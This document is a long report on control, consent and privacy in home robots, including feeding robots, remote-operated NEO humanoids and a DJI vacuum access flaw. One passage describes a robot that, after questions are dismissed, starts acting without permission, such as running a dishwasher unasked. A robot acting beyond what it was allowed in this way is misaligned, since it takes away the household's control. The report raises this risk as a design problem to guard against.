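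The model kept a written memory of the routine, divided into phases such as preparing the meal and eating it, so an empty bowl prompted it to bring cereal before breakfast and to clear up afterwards. At the end of each day, it reviewed the video and revised the memory. It chose tasks about five seconds late on the first day and about one second late by the fifth. Systems without such a memory rarely offered help.

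The memory also sometimes led the model to choose a task when the person had only briefly picked something up. Lee and colleagues say that asking would often be right in such cases, but their system has no way to ask. The robot arm could also fail to carry out a task. It succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts across the six tasks, and it delivered the milk in only three of ten.

The researchers then switched to a routine in which the person took vitamins instead of eating cereal. On the first day, the model made worse choices with its old memory than with no memory, but it recovered after one nightly update. That is much faster than waiting for someone to reset a thermostat. Adapting this quickly could also repeat the Nest's mistake with the visiting daughter, because one day of data cannot show whether a change is permanent. The experiment tested only a lasting change.

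Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, examined what happens when people react to a robot's help. Earlier methods had been tested on fixed records of what people did, which didn't include reactions to the robot's actions. Patel and Chernova simulated three households in which a language model played the resident and could accept the robot's action, undo it or move the object somewhere else. Two earlier methods had scored 0.63 and 0.68 on the fixed records, on a scale where 1 means the robot gives all the help that is wanted and none that is not. They scored 0.22 and 0.002 when the simulated resident could react.

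Patel and Chernova's method, GAP, groups a resident's past actions into goals, such as making a cereal breakfast, and learns the usual steps towards each. It then predicts the current goal and the next one. If the resident undoes one of its actions, GAP avoids repeating that action for a while that day. GAP saved the simulated resident 17.7% of their actions, after subtracting the extra work of undoing its mistakes, but it disrupted 11.7%, for example by leaving an object where the resident then had to move it. Even a robot with perfect foresight would have saved only 44.4%, because people often do several things in quick succession. A language model, GPT-4o mini, working without GAP's structure created about 1.7 extra actions for every action the resident would have taken alone. That model is small and fairly old, so current models may do better.

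GAP never asks before it acts. About 62% of its actions were correct when it helped with something the resident was already doing, and 53% when it prepared for something later. With the payoffs from the dining table example, a robot that is right 62% of the time should ask, because asking has an expected value of 5.2 and acting has one of −1.4. A misplaced bowl matters less than scrambled papers, but even if a mistake has a payoff of only −5, asking is still slightly better, at 5.2 compared with 4.3 for acting.

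Neither experiment measured how people feel about help they did not request. Lee and colleagues compared the model's choices with labels they had written themselves. Patel and Chernova used simulated residents because long trials with real people are costly and risky. They cite research on domestic work in which the ideal helper notices what needs doing without being told. But people who value that in a nanny may not want it from a robot that is wrong four times in ten, and only a trial in real homes could show whether they do.

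### Learning when to ask from little feedback

People differ in which chores they want to hand over and how much they mind being asked, and few will answer a long questionnaire about either. *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (Patel and Chernova, 2024) describes a method for learning a user's preferences, including which actions they would rather do themselves, separately from the robot's skills. The robot can then use these preferences to adjust its behaviour across many household tasks.

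A robot can also start with what similar people want. *Toward Deployable Personalization in Robotics* proposes a small set of robot behaviours, each suited to a group of users, because one person's feedback is too sparse and noisy to design a separate behaviour for them. Suppose people in a new owner's group welcome eight out of ten questions about laundry, and the robot treats this as ten earlier answers from the owner. If the owner then dismisses three questions in a row, the estimate falls from 80% to 8 out of 13, or 62%. The robot adapts without concluding from three dismissals that the owner never wants to be asked.

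*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI agents that ask before acting when a request is ambiguous and keep a separate memory for each user. This suits preferences that change, which a fixed profile would miss. In a home, the robot must also identify who answered.

A person who dismisses a question may not want the action, may want it later, or may be tired of questions. LookOut responded to both "no" and "not now" by disappearing. A home robot could offer "not now" and "don't ask about this again" as separate replies, so that each answer corrects the right number in the rule.

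Even a clear request for fewer questions can lead a robot to act without permission. If a family keeps dismissing questions about the dishwasher, the robot will learn that asking is disruptive, which under Horvitz's rule lowers the threshold for acting. The robot would then start running the dishwasher unasked. Dismissals should make the robot ask fewer questions, but it should need separate permission before it acts on its own.

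## How much control people want, from delegation to the off switch

Participants in the Nottingham workshops argued about how to take control back from a machine, using cars as their example. A man who had imagined a car that would not start for a driver with a bleeding passenger concluded that "the most important thing on a machine is the off button". Another participant agreed that technology needs an off switch but wondered what form it should take, since nobody wants it to work while the car is doing 70 miles an hour. A woman pointed out that making the car "totally dumb" would also remove the cruise control and the automatic gearbox, and she described control as a "sliding scale of how smart do I want this car to be".

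These participants had different needs in mind. Cutting the power would not help the driver with the bleeding passenger, who only needs to overrule one decision. Nor would it help a driver who stops trusting the car on a motorway, who needs it to slow down and pull over before it shuts down.

A single autonomy setting for the whole house would also be too crude, because a family that turned it down to stop unwanted grocery orders would lose automatic heating too.

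### Stopping a robot that is holding something

Switching off a thermostat rarely hurts anyone straight away, but a humanoid robot needs its motors to stay upright. If a stop button simply cut power to the motors, the robot could fall on the person who pressed it or drop a pan of hot water.

A stop button can cut the power at once, stop the machine before cutting the power, or stop the machine and leave the motors on so that it holds its position. Cutting the power at once is fine for a robot vacuum, but a robot holding a pan has to stop moving towards people while keeping its balance and grip. It should then offer ways to finish, such as putting the pan down or backing away, and should not resume the chore until someone tells it to.

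A person often has to choose what a robot does after it is stopped, because the safe choice depends on the situation. Someone whose sleeve is caught in the gripper needs the robot to let go, while someone leaning on it to get out of the bath needs it to keep holding.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues) describes a robot arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves and has several ways to stop. Users can reach an emergency button throughout the meal. A monitoring program checks 60 times a second that the button and the force sensor are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. If the arm receives no all-clear for half a second, it stops, so a software crash has the same effect as pressing the button. The arm also stops if the fork meets more than 1 newton of force, about the weight of a small apple,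 on its way to the face.

For less urgent problems, users can pause the arm in an app and choose from several next steps. They can also steer the arm themselves. Someone who starts coughing with a fork in front of their mouth needs these options, because stopping the arm leaves the fork in the way. Dropping a piece of broccoli does little harm, but a robot that supports a person's weight would have to keep supporting them even after its monitoring software failed.

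### Ways to control a system without switching it off

People can control a system before, during or after an action, and each method has its own weakness:

| Form of control | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Halting the robot on its way upstairs with the laundry | Someone has to notice the problem in time |
| Correcting | Moving a glass to a different shelf | The robot may take a one-off change for a new rule |
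| Approving | Confirming a grocery order | People who get many requests may stop reading them |
| Scheduling | Setting the vacuum to start at ten | Routines change |
| Teaching | Showing the robot how to fold a towel | One example may not cover the next towel |
| Limiting | Keeping the robot out of bedrooms, or away from knives | Someone has to foresee the problem |

Approval seems to matter most when a machine moves close to people. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a study of robotic furniture for people growing old at home, participants often wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer, so that it would not surprise or injure anyone. They welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or the task was routine, such as taking medicine, but otherwise preferred the furniture to wait for a request. A separate setting for each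 task would not capture these preferences, because the same person may want the drawer to open by itself at one moment and not at another.

Limiting which rooms a robot may enter also protects privacy. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a study of homes with several robots, participants felt watched once they realised how much the robots could perceive. The paper recommends letting people set what robots may do and where they may go, and never letting a robot decide by itself whether to share data online.

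People differ widely in how much control they want to delegate. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) reports a survey of 126 people, nearly all in Germany, about assistants in cars. For most functions, the average preference was between level 1 and level 2, meaning the assistant should make suggestions or get approval before acting. People were more willing to delegate weather updates (2.77) than the temperature (1.66) or their seat position (1.58), but answers varied so much that no level was a clear favourite for any function. These figures may not apply to homes, where many people already let a thermostat control the temperature.

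### Robot autonomy and human control can rise together

Researchers often place robots on a single scale that runs from full human control to full autonomy. On such a scale, any increase in the robot's autonomy reduces the human's part. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers and found that 235 of them stated or implied a definition of autonomy. In 178 of those, autonomy meant that a robot works without a human operator. Kim and colleagues argue that the word covers six different things:

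- Operational autonomy is how little a human operator is involved while the robot is running.
- Intentional autonomy is how far the robot pursues a goal. A robot that wanders at random has no operator, but it has no goal either.
- Shared autonomy is how far a person and the robot both take a deliberate part.
- Non-deterministic autonomy is how much the instructions leave open beforehand. "Go to the kitchen" leaves more open than "forward one metre, then turn left".
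- Cognitive autonomy is how far the robot reasons and makes decisions, including moral ones.
- Physical autonomy is how freely the robot can move, and how long it can run without recharging.

Many earlier models assume that if a human does 90% of the work, the robot must do the other 10%. Kim and colleagues treat human and robot involvement as independent, so both can be high at once. Their example is a swarm of drones that actively pursue goals while an operator stays closely involved. In a kitchen, a robot could cook a whole meal while a person tastes the sauce and keeps changing the recipe.

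The taxonomy shows that a robot can have more autonomy without people having less control, but not how often this happens. It also measures how involved a human operator is, but not whether that operator is the home's owner or a stranger in an office. For a household, who the operator is may matter more than how autonomous the robot is.

### Who programs the robot, and who moves it

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, tested this difference. The team, which is separate from the Nest researchers, surveyed 21 people about their sense of agency, meaning a person's feeling of controlling actions and their consequences. Participants watched a 90-second video of Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm, doing household jobs. They then read descriptions of four versions:

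- A fully autonomous robot takes commands and can also start chores when it sees a need.
- A robot that the user programs learns from demonstrations and then works alone. The user can take over with a controller.
- A professional operates a third robot remotely, doing tasks that the user has scheduled.
- The user drives the last robot and controls all its movements, from home or elsewhere.

For each version, participants answered six questions about control, intention, predictability, free will, decision making and responsibility. The researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and fitted a statistical model:

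Sense of agency = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980AT + 1.250R

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, T is 1 if a third party programs or operates it, and R is 1 if the user trusts that third party. Otherwise each is 0. The fully autonomous robot counts as involving a third party because its manufacturer wrote the program. The model predicts these ratings:

| Who is in charge | Calculation | Predicted rating |
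|---|---|---|
| The user drives the robot | 3.365 | 3.4 |
| The user programs the robot | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs the robot | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.5 |
| A remote operator drives the robot | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.4 |
| A trusted remote operator drives the robot | 3.365 − 1.996 + 1.250 | 2.6 |

If only the user is involved, autonomy lowers the rating by about 0.9. If a third party is involved, autonomy makes almost no difference, because −0.865 and +0.980 nearly cancel. People apparently felt about equally powerless whether a company's software or a company's employee moved the robot.

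Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot can act autonomously and still "highly" preserve the user's sense of agency, provided the user programs it. That conclusion seems too strong, because the predicted rating of 2.5 is one point above the rating for the manufacturer's program but still below 3, the scale's neutral point.

The robots' descriptions may also explain part of that one-point gap. Only the self-programmed robot came with a controller for taking over, and only the fully autonomous one could start chores without a command. Participants may have been responding to the controller as much as to the programming. A fairer test would give both robots the same controller and the same freedom to start work.

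Trust had a large effect, but the table includes it only for the remote operator. The same sum for a fully autonomous robot from a trusted manufacturer gives 2.7, slightly more than for a robot that people program themselves. The researchers do not report that figure, and trust in a company may work differently from trust in an operator. If the figure holds, winning customers' trust could increase their sense of agency as much as letting them program the robot.

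### Which robot people want for which task

The researchers then asked participants to rank the four robots for eight tasks, but left two tasks out of the analysis because they had caused confusion. The more risk people saw in a task, the more they wanted to be involved. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was.

For watering plants and bringing in the mail while the user was away, participants preferred the fully autonomous robot and the one they could program. "I can teach it and test it", one wrote of the programmable robot. The other two robots were most often ranked last. More than a third of participants worried about security or trust, for instance because an operator could see their parcels and address. One would trust a stranger with the plants only if the stranger was also "a plant person".

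People ranked the options differently for feeding the dog and for playing a board game with their ill mother. Most often, they wanted to drive the robot themselves, but they were divided on their second choice. Some liked having an operator because it resembled hiring a pet sitter, or because a human behind the robot might make their mother less lonely. Others preferred a robot they had programmed, since it would represent them better. About a fifth of participants said they distrusted third parties, and all of them ranked the robot they could program above the operator.

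People wanted the most control in the two tasks where health was at stake, which were making a snack for a young child with allergies and fetching the user's prescribed medicine after surgery. A large majority chose to drive the robot themselves, and one participant wrote, "I only trust myself here". The fully autonomous robot was the least popular option.

A strong sense of agency does not make the snack safe, however. A parent who steers a robot arm over a video link can also pick up the wrong jar, and some participants doubted that they could control the robot well. Participants had another reason to want the controls, because they could turn off each robot in the survey only with a switch on its body, which nobody can reach from out of town. With a reliable remote stop, some might have delegated more.

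The 21 participants were a convenience sample from an American university. Eighteen were women, all were between 18 and 34, and nearly all had some college education. They had little experience of robots and answered from written descriptions, so the study shows what they expected to feel. The model's results are also given to more decimal places than a sample of 21 can support. One part of the result is supported by research with people using a robot. According to Yang and colleagues, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) found that more autonomy improved performance on a grasping task but weakened people's sense of agency.

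How much people warm to a robot may be separate from their sense of agency. In *Evaluation of Impression Difference of a Domestic Mobile Manipulator*, Yamamoto, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025) had a household robot fetch and carry things under different kinds of control. People felt most affinity with it when it was autonomous, less when it combined autonomy with remote control, and least when someone controlled it remotely. Yang's participants, by contrast, rated their sense of agency about equally low with the autonomous robot and with the operator.

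### People who depend on a robot to eat

People who need help eating have stronger reasons to care about control, but less energy to exercise it. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues tested a feeding robot with ten people aged 28 to 57 who had mobility impairments. With the least autonomous version of the robot, the user chose the food, the angle of the fork, how it approached the mouth and when to feed. In three other versions, the robot decided either how to pick up the food, when to feed the user or how to approach the mouth.

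Participants had no clear preference among these versions. They thought the least autonomous one took more effort than a fully autonomous one they had tried earlier, but they did not find that automating a single step helped much. One man disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything else, with one exception: "what I do want to control is the speed". No single level on a scale of autonomy would describe his choice.

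The comparison gave human control an advantage, because the researchers had tuned the robot so that any option the user picked would work, but deliberately added errors to some of the autonomous trials. With only ten participants, the study could also have missed a real preference. Participants said they would tolerate the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making mistakes near the mouth about 25% of the time. People with milder impairments expected more of the robot, probably because they had better alternatives to it.

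Yang's participants preferred to drive the robot themselves for the riskiest tasks, but people who have tried driving one find it much less attractive. One man in the feeding study, who had used a robot arm without any autonomy, estimated that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth that way would take him about 45 minutes. Trials in the study took 1.5 minutes on average.

Nanavati and colleagues found that manual control can be a useful backup. One of the co-authors, a man with quadriplegia, used their robot for ten meals at home over five days. Reflections sometimes interfered with its face detection, and he did not want the fork coming near his eyes, so he steered it himself. To make this easier, he found a resting position from which one button press turned a single joint and brought the fork to his mouth.

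He also switched between automatic and manual control when the robot had trouble picking up food. He said he would have become frustrated by the repeated failures without that option. The robot picked up at least 80% of the bites on its own in only five of the ten meals. Researchers set up the equipment and stayed nearby, so the trial does not show how well a family would manage without expert help.

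### Feeling in control without giving commands

*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) proposes "implicit control", in which a robot adapts to things people do anyway, so that they feel in control without the effort. The researchers re-examined comments from users of two feeding robots. One robot used a system called WAFFLE, which detects head movements, chewing and speech through sensors on a pair of glasses. The robot's arm waits while the person is busy and moves forward when they seem ready.

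In the original trial, *WAFFLE* (2025), 15 people compared the glasses with two other ways of timing a robot's bites: feeding at fixed intervals and waiting for them to open their mouths. The glasses received 87% of first-place votes when people ate alone and 67% when they ate in company. Opening the mouth, the only method with a direct command, came last, partly because it interrupted conversation. People eating in company also felt more in control with the glasses than with fixed intervals.

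Some people still wanted an explicit signal. One participant using the glasses had to think of a way to delay the next bite. Another noticed that the robot sometimes didn't detect that he was still chewing, and people who had to watch for such mistakes lost some of the benefit.

The second robot, CRAFTT, monitored the user's face for signs of discomfort and adjusted the fork's approach speed and how close it came. Nobody told the 26 participants which version adapted to them. One said afterwards, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions". That belief could be dangerous if wrong, since the system was built to adjust the approach, not to serve as a stop button. Gupta and colleagues suggest that designers can combine implicit control with an explicit safety override, which seems essential for any robot that approaches a person's face.

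### Teaching a robot oneself

In end-user programming, people teach or configure a robot themselves, and it then acts on its own. They might demonstrate how to put away the mugs, write a rule such as "unload the dishwasher after breakfast", or explain in ordinary words what the robot should do differently. The software then has to apply the lesson to different mugs on different days.

A demonstration does not show a robot which details matter. Someone who puts a red mug on the top shelf may be sorting by colour, by size or by owner. The robot can ask, or it can try a blue mug while the person watches and corrects it. This supervised attempt is as important as the demonstration, because it lets people see what the robot has learned before they leave it to work alone.

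*Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes two feeding systems that users can personalise. FEAST lets people create their own gestures for controlling the robot, and its developers tested it in homes for five days with two community researchers. VoicePilot uses a language model to interpret spoken instructions, and 11 older adults have tried it. According to the paper, nobody has yet combined such personalisation with support for eating with other people for a wide range of users.

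The man who ate ten meals at home showed how much programming a motivated user will accept. He willingly adjusted the arm's positions and tested the results, calling this "the sweet spot" because he did not have to type code. But when the researchers discussed letting him customise the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he told them to automate it completely: "Just the thought of it makes my head hurt."

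Yang's survey probably overstates how independent self-programmed robots will be of their makers. Its model treats them as free of third parties, but a robot that learns from demonstrations still runs on the manufacturer's software, and an update could change how it interprets earlier demonstrations. To keep users in charge, the manufacturer would need to preserve what they have taught the robot and tell them when an update affects it.

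### The work of staying in control

Every form of control takes someone's time. The Nottingham researchers showed participants a dashboard that proposed actions and let Donald negotiate over them. One participant liked the idea, but another replied that there was "an awful lot of complexity in that". A household that buys a robot to have less to do might reasonably object to managing a long list of permissions.

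Research on smart homes supports this objection. For *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home*, Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) visited or interviewed 42 people in 31 Australian households with smart devices. They use the term "digital housekeeping" for setting up, updating and fixing devices, and found that men did most of it. One man spent up to 12 hours a week on what he called his hobby, and another's work on the system took him away from other household chores.

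Many of the men enjoyed tinkering, at least at first. One man thought anyone without a background in IT would "probably be screwed". Most of the women were less patient with devices that went wrong and just wanted them to work, and some found online support forums unwelcoming. Exceptions included a single mother who ran her home with a voice assistant and a woman with a debilitating disability who found smart devices "absolutely brilliant".

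These households were early adopters, and most included an adult who worked in technology or engineering. They may have spent more time on their systems than ordinary buyers would, because they enjoyed it. They were also better at it, so other people would probably give up on the same problems sooner.

If one partner does all this work, the other has granular control only in theory. Strengers and colleagues warn that one person usually manages the technology, which makes it easier for that person to monitor or lock out everyone else. They want manufacturers to make products that need less digital housekeeping, which would help both people who find the work tedious and people who feel shut out of it.

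For people who rely on care, the work of setting up a robot can fall on their caregivers. The man with the feeding robot expected his caregivers to offer to feed him themselves if setup took too long, and he thought that would be reasonable. A robot that lets its user eat more independently can still go unused if it adds to a busy caregiver's work.

### What good defaults can and cannot replace

Good defaults can remove much of this work. A new robot might tidy the living room and water the plants without asking, but need approval before it spends money, throws anything away or enters a bedroom. These settings follow the pattern in Yang's survey, where people readily delegated simple chores and wanted more control as the risk rose. They also let people keep control of spending without having to make decisions about routine chores.

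Defaults work best when people can change them as soon as they become annoying, without looking for a menu. A robot could also let people try a new setting for a week before it becomes permanent.

A manufacturer cannot know that a child is allergic to nuts or that two sisters do not share clothes, so the robot has to ask. It should ask about allergies before it makes its first snack. A default setting cannot settle a disagreement between partners about whether the robot may enter the study. The company may also choose a default for its own reasons, such as earning a commission on automatic orders.

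Leaving everything on its default settings may also do little for how much control people feel they have. In Yang's model, a robot that runs entirely on the manufacturer's program scores 1.5. Some participants said that choosing to buy and use a robot would make them feel responsible for what it did, so a robot left on its defaults won't necessarily feel like an imposition to its buyer. A partner, child or guest who had no part in that choice would not have the same reason to feel in control. They at least need a way to stop the robot without an account, a password or help from the person who set it up.

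## Remote operators, manufacturers and the data that leaves the home

A participant in the Nottingham workshops worried about "who else has a relationship with your house". A thermostat's maker may know when people are at home. A humanoid robot carries cameras, microphones and hands from room to room, so an outsider with access to it can learn and do much more. Several kinds of outsider might have that access:

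- The manufacturer writes the software, updates it and may keep recordings to train later versions.
- A remote operator sees and hears the home through the robot and moves its arms.
- A cloud provider runs the servers that carry or store the data.
- Advertisers would like to know what a household owns and what it is running out of.
- An intruder can exploit a weakness in any of the others' systems.

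1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists service providers, advertising partners, police with a warrant and any new owner of the company as possible recipients of personal information. 1X makes the NEO humanoid, but it wrote this policy for its website. The policy covers names, payments and browsing, not video from a robot or sessions with an operator.

Mehammer (2026), in *Softbank kan bli hovedeier i robotselskapet 1X*, reported in August that the Japanese investor SoftBank might become 1X's main owner, in a deal valuing the company at about 56 billion Norwegian kroner. A family that chose NEO because it trusted 1X could then end up relying on an owner it had never considered.

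### One chore with a remote operator

The home robot NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. According to 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, the robot works autonomously by default, and owners can book a company employee, called a 1X Expert, for any chore it does not know. Suppose a family books an Expert on Sunday evening to do the laundry at 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

Booking is the best-documented step. The company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes how owners list their chores, choose a time and schedule an Expert to "guide" the robot through unfamiliar ones. "Guide" understates the operator's role. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes operators who wear virtual-reality headsets and steer the robot with two handheld controllers.

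The operator needs the owner's approval. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners can block any remote control they have not approved, and BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that they can end a session at any time. It is unclear whether booking a session counts as approval or the owner must confirm again when it starts. The difference matters if, for example, a child is home sick on the day of the session. A second confirmation would let the owner cancel, but someone would have to be free to answer, and many families will book an operator because they will be out.

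During the session, the operator works from 1X's headquarters in California and sees and hears the home through NEO's cameras and microphones, according to BGR. The operator can therefore overhear a phone call while using the robot to fold towels.

Accounts of how 1X hides people from the operator vary. The Jerusalem Post describes blurring whole figures, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes a promise to blur the faces of people who do not wish to appear. Road to VR says only that NEO can "potentially" blur people. Blurring only the face protects people much less, because an operator who worked in the same home every week would soon recognise them by their build and clothes. It also does not disguise their voices.

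Owners of 1X's NEO robot can make rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms no-go zones, which Ynetnews says the robot may not enter under remote control. But 1X lists two fisheye cameras among NEO's parts, and fisheye lenses have a very wide view. A robot in the hallway could still see through an open bedroom door, so the family would also need to shut the door to keep the room out of view.

A light shows people in the room when a remote operator is present. BGR reports that the robot's ears turn blue. 1X confirms that rings on the ears show the robot's status, but its examples are battery level and attention, so people would have to learn which signal means that a stranger is watching. Older people who saw a blue light on the robot cat described earlier thought it signalled a medical emergency. Someone in the next room would not see the ears, but the microphones might still pick up what they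 said.

After the session, the recording may become training data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X's FAQ, where the company says it uses data from real tasks to improve NEO's abilities and safety. 1X says it does not sell this data or use it to profile owners, and that owners can opt out. Households therefore contribute data unless they object. 1X could also keep its promise not to sell recordings and still share them with contractors or hand them over in response to a warrant.

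### Promises, tests and deliveries

1X itself has described the booking, the status lights and the use of data for training, but the evidence for approval, blurring and no-go zones comes from press accounts of the company's promises. Its written commitments to buyers are also weak. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe the product information on its website as "no more than a general illustration" and not a warranty. Buyers see the full terms of sale only when they complete the purchase.

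Journalists have tried NEO on chores, but that does not test its safeguards. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), from the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, recounts a Wall Street Journal reporter's day with NEO. An operator controlled the robot throughout as it put forks in the dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water. When the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork tried it, the robot could not pick up an object from the floor, and a human again had to finish the work. Testing the blurring would require someone to watch the operator's screen while people walked past the robot.

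Few customers, if any, have lived with these arrangements. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that robots from 1X's new factory go to internal testing, including in homes, before any are delivered to customers. The company planned to deliver to its first private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

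Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" on 3 November, although some 1X employees had taken home defective NEO heads to run their televisions and other devices. An investor's profile of the company, Contrary Research's *1X*, reports "initial consumer deployments", which could mean test homes. It is unclear whether any paying customer had a NEO by early December 2026.

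### Whether a better robot needs the household's data

1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that Road to VR quotes, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." He called this a "social contract" that anyone buying the NEO robot in 2026 accepts. Owners can choose how much data to share, and sharing more can make the robot more useful.

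The argument is partly convincing. Компьютерра points out that parts stay in the same place in a factory, while at home a cat may be asleep on the keyboard or someone may have moved the cups overnight. It adds that simulations reproduce this variety poorly. Figure's results also suggest that data on human behaviour can be very valuable. But neither point shows that the data has to come from paying customers, since a company could also rent homes or pay volunteers.

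Børnich's argument also combines three uses of data. An operator needs live video to do the laundry, the robot needs to store where the family keeps its towels, and the company wants recordings to train a model that will serve everyone. A family could refuse the third use and still have its laundry done and its towels put away in the right place.

A family that refused to share data would barely affect the quality of its own robot. The Next Web reports that 1X aims to build 10,000 robots in the factory's first year. If all of them sent equal amounts of data, each home would supply 0.01% of the total. A family that takes part therefore gives up privacy for an improvement it would get almost in full anyway. Børnich could fairly reply that no robot would improve if every family refused. That is a good argument for paying families who contribute, or charging them less, but a weaker one for including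 them by default.

Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer who used to head the internet and technology bureau of the New York attorney general's office, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on data from people's homes, the process is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". That data ranges from where people keep the dish soap to live video of their children. A family that opts out after six months can stop further use of its recordings, but cannot count on removing their effect on a model that has already been trained. McGee also warned that a subpoena, a search warrant or an intruder could expose data that people believed was private.

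Defenders of remote operation answer that people already let cleaners and plumbers into their homes, BGR reports. The comparison is fair for a single visit, but a family meets its cleaner, can see which drawers the cleaner opens, and does not expect the cleaner to leave with a video. In the survey on sense of agency, people felt much more in control when they trusted the operator, and trust is hard to build with an employee the family may never meet.

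### What the owner's approval means for guests and children

Suppose that on Tuesday the grandmother is visiting and the daughter has brought a friend home. The owner approved the session, and the social contract Børnich described is with the buyer. The grandmother hasn't agreed to anything. She may not know that robots can have operators, and if she notices the blue ears, she may think they are decoration.

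The robot could announce, before the operator connects, that a 1X employee is about to see and hear the room, and let anyone present postpone the session. A guest could then delay the laundry, which seems a minor inconvenience. The robot would have to repeat the announcement whenever someone new came in during the session.

Scheduling sessions for when the house is empty would keep guests off camera, but nobody would be there to notice if the operator stopped to read a letter on the table. A family could ask for a recording of the session, though this would create another copy of the video that somebody could lose or misuse.

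Parents normally decide for their own children, but agreeing to have a robot do the laundry does not mean agreeing to let a company train its models on video of a child. The parents also have no authority to consent for their daughter's friend. A system could request separate consent for live viewing and for training, and exclude from training any recording that shows someone it does not recognise. 1X would then lose useful examples of homes with visitors, and the robot would have to store the faces or voices of everyone in the household to identify people reliably.

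Family members may also watch through a home robot's cameras. 1X lets owners pilot NEO from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset, so one partner could use the robot to spy on another.

### What people told the Duke researchers

For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues at Duke University interviewed 19 people in the United States about the protections they would expect from a social robot, meaning one designed to interact with people by following social rules. The interviews took place in March and April 2024 and lasted 37 minutes on average. The participants' average age was 46, and all of them owned a smart-home device and had used an AI chatbot.

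The researchers deceived the participants about the robot so that people would treat it as a real product. They had combined the features of five products sold on Amazon into a single description, but said they were helping an established company that was designing this robot and wanted feedback. The university's ethics board approved the deception. After all the interviews, the researchers explained it in writing and offered to remove anyone's data, but nobody asked them to.

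They also kept privacy out of the recruitment advert and did not mention it until the last part of the interview. Almost all the participants had raised privacy or security concerns by then, which is better evidence that people care than a yes to a direct question. But participants who believed a company was listening may have focused on features it could add and said less about whether such a robot should exist.

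Some participants wanted a light or sound to show when the robot was collecting data. A few wanted to cover or unplug its sensors, and one asked for "a kill switch to not have anything be recorded". A physical control appeals to people who doubt the software, because they can see for themselves that a lens is covered.

Most participants had little concern about buying the robot for themselves, but most had at least one privacy or security concern about a child using it. Those who worried about children asked for parental controls more than anything else. One father wanted the robot to ask each time before it used his child's image.

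Such requests, taken literally, could become unbearable, because a robot that walks around a family home has a child in view much of the time. It would make more sense for the robot to use its cameras freely to avoid stepping on the child, but ask before storing a picture or sending one to the company.

Another participant said the robot could be very helpful with medical matters as long as it complied with HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. But HIPAA covers organisations such as healthcare providers and insurers, and does not normally apply to a robot that a family buys for itself, even one that reminds someone to take their pills. Bell and colleagues note a similar gap in the US law on children's online privacy, which restricts collecting data from children under 13 but not data about them. If a robot films a child playing while it talks to a parent, that law might not apply.

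The paper's introduction attributes both the wish for repeated permission and the expectation about HIPAA to participants in general, but its results quote only one person for each. Both reactions are plausible, though the study cannot show how common they are.

People also found it hard to foresee what a moving robot might do. Only a few worried about its ability to navigate, though one imagined it going through her purse and looking at her credit cards. Another said she would not know where to begin until she had experienced such a robot. The robot described to them had cameras, voice recognition and an internet connection, but no remote operator. The interviews therefore show what people want from a robot that collects data, but very little about whether they would let a stranger control it.

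### How one man gained access to thousands of robot vacuums

In February 2026 a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to use a PlayStation controller to drive his new DJI Romo, the first robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker. When his homemade app contacted DJI's servers, about 7,000 vacuums around the world responded. The technology site The Verge published his account in *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*.

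Azdoufal had used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI. A server that connects owners to their robots has to check the user's identity and then whether that user may use that robot. According to *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a misconfiguration on DJI's side let his credentials work on other people's devices in 24 countries.

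He could steer the vacuums and watch and listen through their live cameras and microphones, which he told The Verge he had tried with a friend. He could also watch the vacuums map each room and produce a floor plan of the home. TechSpot adds that the app revealed where the homes were. Together, this information would be useful to a burglar. Owners would probably not have noticed, since a vacuum that is sending video to a stranger can look the same as one that is only cleaning.

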